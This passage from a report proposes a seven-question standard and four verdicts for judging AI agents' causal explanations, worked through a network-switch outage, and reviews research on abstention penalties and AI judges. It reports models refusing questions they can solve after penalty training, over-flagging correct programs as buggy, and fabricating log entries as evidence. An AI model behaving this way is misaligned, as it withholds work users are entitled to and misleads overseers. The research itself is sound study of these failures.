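Walton, in *Abductive, presumptive and plausible arguments*, quotes a list that John and Susan Josephson published in 1994. They give abduction nearly the same form as the textbook rule, but conclude only that the best hypothesis is probably true. How far to trust that conclusion depends on six things:

- how decisively the hypothesis beats its rivals
- how good it is on its own
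- how reliable the data are
- how thorough the search for rivals was
- the costs of being wrong and the benefits of being right
- how urgently someone needs a conclusion, given that they could look for more evidence first

In the Josephsons' example, a driver pulls into a filling station because the gauge reads nearly empty. A broken gauge would also explain the reading, but he has no reason to suspect one, and he remembers that he last filled the tank a long time ago. The last two items on the list also matter here, since an unnecessary stop is much less trouble than running out of fuel on the motorway.

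Walton's own version has four questions: how satisfactory the explanation is by itself, how much better it is than the alternatives so far, how thorough the search has been, and whether it would be better to keep looking. Even good answers show only that the explanation is a plausible hypothesis. Walton treats the argument as a dialogue in which a good critical question suspends acceptance until the other side answers it. An engineer therefore doesn't have to prove that a switch works before declining to accept a switch fault as the explanation. But a language model can answer any question fluently, so she should count only the answers she can check against records.

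Walton's questions don't cover whether the data are reliable. His argument starts from facts that neither side disputes, which is reasonable for two people looking at the same fossil but a poor starting point when a model may have invented one of the facts.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence analysts to assess plausible alternative hypotheses, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their minds. It also gives probability words fixed ranges. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45% to 55%, "likely" 55% to 80%, and "very likely" 80% to 95%. Analysts must distinguish the probability of an event from their confidence in the basis for that probability, and may not state both in one sentence.

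The newest recommendations, in King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), are for AI scientists. King writes that a proposed mechanism should predict observations beyond those used to construct it and specify the conditions under which it would fail. If several mechanisms fit the same observations, the system should design an intervention to distinguish between them. King also wants one part of the system to generate hypotheses and independent parts to decide whether to accept them. Every claim should carry a record of the evidence, analyses and remaining uncertainty.

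King's criteria for ranking explanations include prior probability, simplicity and compatibility with background knowledge. An evaluator who scored each separately would probably count the same merit more than once, because simplicity and compatibility with background knowledge usually raise an explanation's prior probability.

### Seven questions

The following standard is this report's own proposal. It draws on all four lists and on results from the earlier sections. No organisation has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether it helps people judge explanations better.

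1. Is there a pattern to explain? Compare how often the outcome occurs with and without the supposed influence, and check that a reporting rule or a shared trend didn't create the difference.
2. Is all the cited evidence real and consistent with the posit? Open every log entry, measurement and paper that the explanation cites. Then look for anything in the system's own data that contradicts it.
3. Does the posit explain more than one independent fact? Two alerts that follow from each other by definition count as one fact. A posit that explains only one fact may still be right, as the neutrino was, but it then depends more heavily on question 6.
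4. Which rivals did the system consider, and how did it find them? The best of several false explanations is still false, so the list needs a catch-all and some evidence about how often lists like it contain the truth.
5. Does explanatory merit count only once? Simplicity and unity can affect the priors and likelihoods, but they earn no bonus afterwards.
6. What new observation does the posit predict? The best test uses data that the system neither saw nor produced, and an outcome that the rivals make improbable.
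7. Does the wording match the support? Check both the strength of the claim and the kind of evidence it implies.

The first two questions come first because they are usually quick to answer and can make the others unnecessary.

### Four verdicts

The answers lead to one of four verdicts, each of which allows the author of an explanation to say something different.

| Verdict | Answers that lead to it | What the author may say about a switch |
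|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The explanation cites evidence that doesn't exist, contradicts the system's own data, or claims a kind of support that it lacks | Nothing, until the author corrects the claim |
| Permissible conjecture | There is a pattern, the cited evidence is real, and the author offers the posit only as something to investigate | "It could be the switch" |
| Leading hypothesis | In addition, someone has looked for rivals, and the posit is more probable than any other named cause with its merit counted once | "The switch is the best candidate so far" |
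| Assertable conclusion | In addition, its probability passes a threshold that depends on the stakes, and it has survived a test or comes from a method with a good record on similar cases | "The switch has probably failed" |

An evaluator who calls an explanation a fabrication is judging the explanation as written, not the cause it proposes. If a model invents a log entry as evidence of a switch fault and an engineer deletes the entry, what remains may still be a good conjecture. Exaggeration is easier to correct, because the author only has to change a word before the evaluator judges the claim again.

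If there is no pattern, the posited cause has nothing to explain, and the evaluator can disregard it. A model that reports an effect in the data when the rates are equal has fabricated the effect.

For the threshold, the standard uses a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Suppose a correct assertion is worth 1, a wrong one costs λ, and saying nothing is worth 0. Asserting the claim is then worthwhile on average if:

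probability of being right > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

If a wrong assertion does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. The standard also sets a minimum of 50%, since nobody should assert a claim that is probably false. These thresholds apply to asserting a cause, not to investigating it.

### Three services and an unlogged switch

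At 14:05, a company's checkout, search and messaging services stop responding within two minutes of each other. An AI agent reads the alerts and a map of the company's machines, and blames a network switch that all three services use. The switch keeps no log, so nobody has observed a fault in it. All the numbers in this case are invented.

The answer to the first question is yes. These services rarely fail together, and the alerts are automatic, so the pattern did not come from someone choosing what to report.

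The engineer on call then checks the cited evidence. All five alerts exist, and the map shows the three services behind the same switch. Nothing in the agent's data shows the switch working during the outage. If the agent had written "the switch log shows dropped traffic", the explanation would be a fabrication, because there is no such log.

The agent says one fault accounts for five alerts. Two of the alerts only repeat others, which leaves three independent failures, enough to pass the third question.

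The agent named two rivals, a bad software release and separate faults that happened to coincide. For her priors, the engineer looks up the causes of the company's past alarms. Switches caused 10%, releases 20%, and faults confined to single services 40%. The remaining 30% had other causes, which she groups as the catch-all. The likelihoods are harder, because she has to estimate how likely these three services would be to fail within two minutes under each cause. She settles on 0.6 for the switch, 0.2 for a release, 0.01 for separate faults and 0.1 for the catch-all.

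Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.06, 0.04, 0.004 and 0.03, which add up to 0.134. The switch's posterior is 0.06 ÷ 0.134, or 45%.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of the three failures | Posterior | Posterior if the catch-all's likelihood is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch fault | 0.10 | 0.6 | 45% | 31% |
| Bad release | 0.20 | 0.2 | 30% | 21% |
| Separate faults | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3% | 2% |
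| Catch-all | 0.30 | 0.1 | 22% | 46% |

The switch is more likely than any other named cause, but the actual cause is still probably something else. The switch is therefore a leading hypothesis that cannot yet be asserted as a conclusion, whatever the stakes.

The last column shows how much the result depends on the catch-all's likelihood. If unlisted causes would produce this pattern 30% of the time instead of 10%, the switch's probability falls to 31%. The switch is still the most probable named cause, but the catch-all is now more probable than any of them, so the engineer should spend some of her time looking for other candidates. The switch and the catch-all are equally probable when the catch-all's likelihood is 0.2. The switch's probability exceeds 50% only if that likelihood is below about 0.05, and she has no good reason to put it so low.

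The fifth question is there to prevent evaluators from counting simplicity twice. The agent's report correctly stresses that one broken switch is a simpler explanation than several faults, but the likelihoods already reflect this, because a single switch fault makes the three failures 60 times as probable as separate faults do. If the engineer favoured the simple explanation as strongly as Lombrozo's students did and multiplied its odds by four, the probability of a switch fault would rise from 45% to 76% without any new evidence.

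The engineer asks instead what else a switch fault would cause. The map lists a fourth service on the same switch, a rarely used reporting tool with no alerts. The agent had no data on whether it was running. Going back to her first figures, she estimates how likely the fourth service is to have failed too under each cause, given the three known failures. Then she tries to open the reporting tool and finds that it is down.

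| Cause | Probability before the check | Likelihood of a fourth failure | Probability after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch fault | 45% | 0.9 | 79% |
| Bad release | 30% | 0.2 | 12% |
| Separate faults | 3% | 0.05 | less than 1% |
| Catch-all | 22% | 0.2 | 9% |

The probability of the switch rises to 79%, only slightly above the 76% that the unearned bonus would have produced. But the check could have counted against the switch. If the reporting tool had been running, the probability would have fallen to 9% and the bad release would have become the leading hypothesis. A bonus for simplicity can only raise the probability, because the explanation is equally simple whether or not it is true.

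Whether 79% is enough depends on the consequences of being right or wrong. If announcing the wrong cause would do three times as much harm as announcing the right one would do good, the threshold is 75%, and the engineer can tell her colleagues that the switch has probably failed. If the company would respond by replacing every switch of that model, a mistake might do nine times as much harm as a correct announcement would do good. The threshold is then 90%, and she should have someone inspect the switch first.

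The directive's vocabulary also fits this result, because 79% falls within "likely". It works less well for the first result, which was 44.8% before rounding and so counts as "unlikely". A report that used only that word might lead people to ignore the switch, so it should also say that no other named cause was as probable.

### Uncertain numbers and untestable causes

The calculation looks more exact than it is. The priors came from records, but the engineer made up the likelihoods. If she uses a likelihood of 0.3 for the catch-all at the first step, the switch's final probability is 67% instead of 79%. If she also thinks that unlisted causes would take down the fourth service 60% of the time, it drops to 46%, and the verdict goes back to "leading hypothesis."

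That second change is plausible, because a failed power supply in the same rack wasn't on the list and would probably take down all four services as well. The check distinguished the switch from a bad release, but not from other faults at the same location. The engineer should therefore report a range and say which estimate it depends on most. An evaluator who sees only "79%" should ask what would have to change to bring it below the threshold.

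If nobody can estimate the probabilities at all, evaluators can still use the seven questions to catch an invented log entry or a missing rival explanation, but not to show that a conclusion is assertable. Making up probabilities to reach that verdict would be dishonest.

Some causes can't be tested when someone proposes them. King recommends rejecting candidates that nobody can distinguish by observation. Physicists who applied this rule strictly might have rejected the neutrino, which went undetected for 26 years after Pauli proposed it. Until someone finds a test, the standard lets such a cause remain a conjecture, or a leading hypothesis if it is more probable than its named rivals.

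A true explanation may also never receive the top verdict. If the switch restarts itself and the company then throws it away, the engineer may never learn more. She can still assert the conclusion if the same method has usually been right about similar outages, but she has no such record for a new kind of cause, so the standard is harder to meet for creative abduction than for selective abduction. A laboratory that used it to decide what to investigate, rather than what to announce, would lose some of its best ideas.

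### When penalties teach models to stay silent

Developers could also use a standard like this to train or grade models, which carries its own risks. The reason to try is that tests that reward only correct answers encourage guessing, because a guess may earn a point and admitting ignorance never does (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). The obvious remedy is to penalise wrong answers.

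Telling a model about the penalty does little to make it abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models, telling them the penalty, allowing them to abstain and asking them to maximise their expected score. The models almost never abstained, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100 points, and they soon scored worse than if they had answered nothing. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models under high penalties often answer even when their stated confidence implies they should abstain.

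Training with penalties can cause the opposite problem. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An ideal reasoner would follow Chow's rule and answer only the questions it was sufficiently likely to get right. The trained models they studied could instead stop answering altogether:

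1. At the start, the model answers nearly everything and loses points on average.
2. Training makes it answer less often. Because the decision to answer depends on machinery that all questions share, the model also becomes less willing to answer questions it can solve.
3. Once it rarely answers, it gets little feedback that would teach it to answer the easy questions again. The part of the training that normally keeps a model close to its original behaviour also loses its force.
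4. The average reward rises from negative towards zero, so the training appears to be working.

In experiments on a small model (1.5 billion parameters), the collapse into refusal took fewer than ten training steps, and the model refused questions it could demonstrably still solve. In a single run with a larger model, the collapse eventually reversed. Not every model collapses, because this happens only if answering everything loses points on average and the model uses shared machinery to decide whether to answer different questions.

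A common training method can also change the penalty without anyone noticing. It compares several responses to the same question and rescales their scores by how much those scores vary. If all but one of the responses are abstentions, the one answer's rescaled score is the same size whether the penalty was 1 or 100. Che and colleagues show that a penalty of 4.5, which should set the threshold at 82%, then acts like a penalty of 1 and sets it at 50%.

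Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance has similar limits. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) give an approximate rule for when a model will keep trying. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, earns r for a success, and can always earn b for an answer that nobody checks, such as "I don't know". Trying then earns more on average when p × r is greater than b. One of their models solved 70% of a set of school maths problems. If a correct solution earns 1 point, "I don't know" must earn less than 0.7 for that model to do better on average by trying. They trained models on maths, programming and logic tasks, and no model abandoned trying in a run where trying initially earned more.

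Rewarding caution too heavily also causes errors. In the programming task, a model could call a program correct, a claim nobody checked, or call it buggy and supply an input on which it failed. When the reward for finding a bug was three times the break-even amount, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Similarly, if developers heavily rewarded an AI reviewer for finding fabrications, it might report them in sound explanations.

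Moderate incentives seem to work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. The review of earlier work in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) adds that how a prompt offers the option to abstain can matter more than the size of the penalty.

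An evaluator who only counts false statements would overlook the harm of saying nothing. If the agent had said nothing about the switch because it was only 45% sure, the engineer might not have thought of trying the reporting tool. ODNI anticipated this problem in human analysts and says they must not "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

Che and colleagues propose that a model should always give an answer along with its confidence, and that training should reward both correct answers and accurate confidence reports. Whoever deploys the model then applies the threshold. In their experiments, this approach increased both accuracy and the number of questions the model answered. It also suits the four verdicts, because the model can offer every hypothesis it has and the evaluator can decide which verdict each one gets. Its weak point is the confidence report,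 since models without this training tend to overstate their confidence.

### AI systems as judges

A company whose agents write thousands of explanations a day can't have people check them all, so it will probably use another model to apply the standard. The largest study of AI judgements of hypotheses gives reasons for caution.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 26 language models proposed hypotheses about research puzzles taken from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. The researchers then asked the scientists who wrote those preprints to rate five hypotheses each about their own research. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue it. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

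Three AI systems from 2025 rated hypotheses using the same instructions. Their ratings correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35 on any scale, where 1 would mean the ratings rose and fell exactly together and 0 would mean no relationship. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, but the AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped. The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, with one judge giving average scores of 6.67 and 4.36 respectively.

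Approval from a judge that rarely rejects anything provides little information. Suppose 20% of explanations are fabrications, and a judge passes 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the fabrications. An explanation that passes is then 83% likely to be sound, up from 80% before judging.

However, the scientists' ratings could be wrong. Nobody tested the hypotheses, the scientists knew that AI had written them, and they preferred ideas that resembled their own. Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts rated 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at only 0.56. The three best AI judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, which the paper treats as comparable to the agreement between the experts. But the average of two experts' scores is less noisy than either expert's scores, so it is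 easier to match. A third expert who agreed with each of the two as well as they agreed with each other would correlate at about 0.63 with their average, so the AI judges were probably still slightly worse than another expert would be.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a better result, in which an AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. That test covered only ten pairs of reports, and its margin of error runs from 54% to 80%.

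AI judges do best with narrow questions. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI judges and five experts applied specific criteria, such as whether a proposed law was valid. The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. *HypoKG* (2026) compares two AI judges' scores for 13,200 biomedical hypotheses. The two judges agreed most on whether a hypothesis was testable (correlation 0.84) and least on whether its claims were in proportion to the evidence (0.67).

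The second of those criteria is close to the standard's seventh question. An AI judge is therefore better suited to the second question, where it can check whether each cited log entry exists, than to deciding whether "probably" is the right word.

Adding a second AI judge may not help. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found that two AI judges of literature reviews agreed with each other on every criterion, including those on which they matched experts poorly. Both probably preferred polished writing. A company can learn more by giving a judge some explanations with planted fabrications and some that engineers have confirmed, then counting how many of each it passes.

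Models are also unlikely to raise the first question unprompted. Bao and colleagues found that scientists propose in only 0.8% of papers that an expected effect is absent, and that every model proposed this much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had proposed it, no model did. Someone therefore has to ask explicitly whether there is anything to explain and check the answer against the counts.
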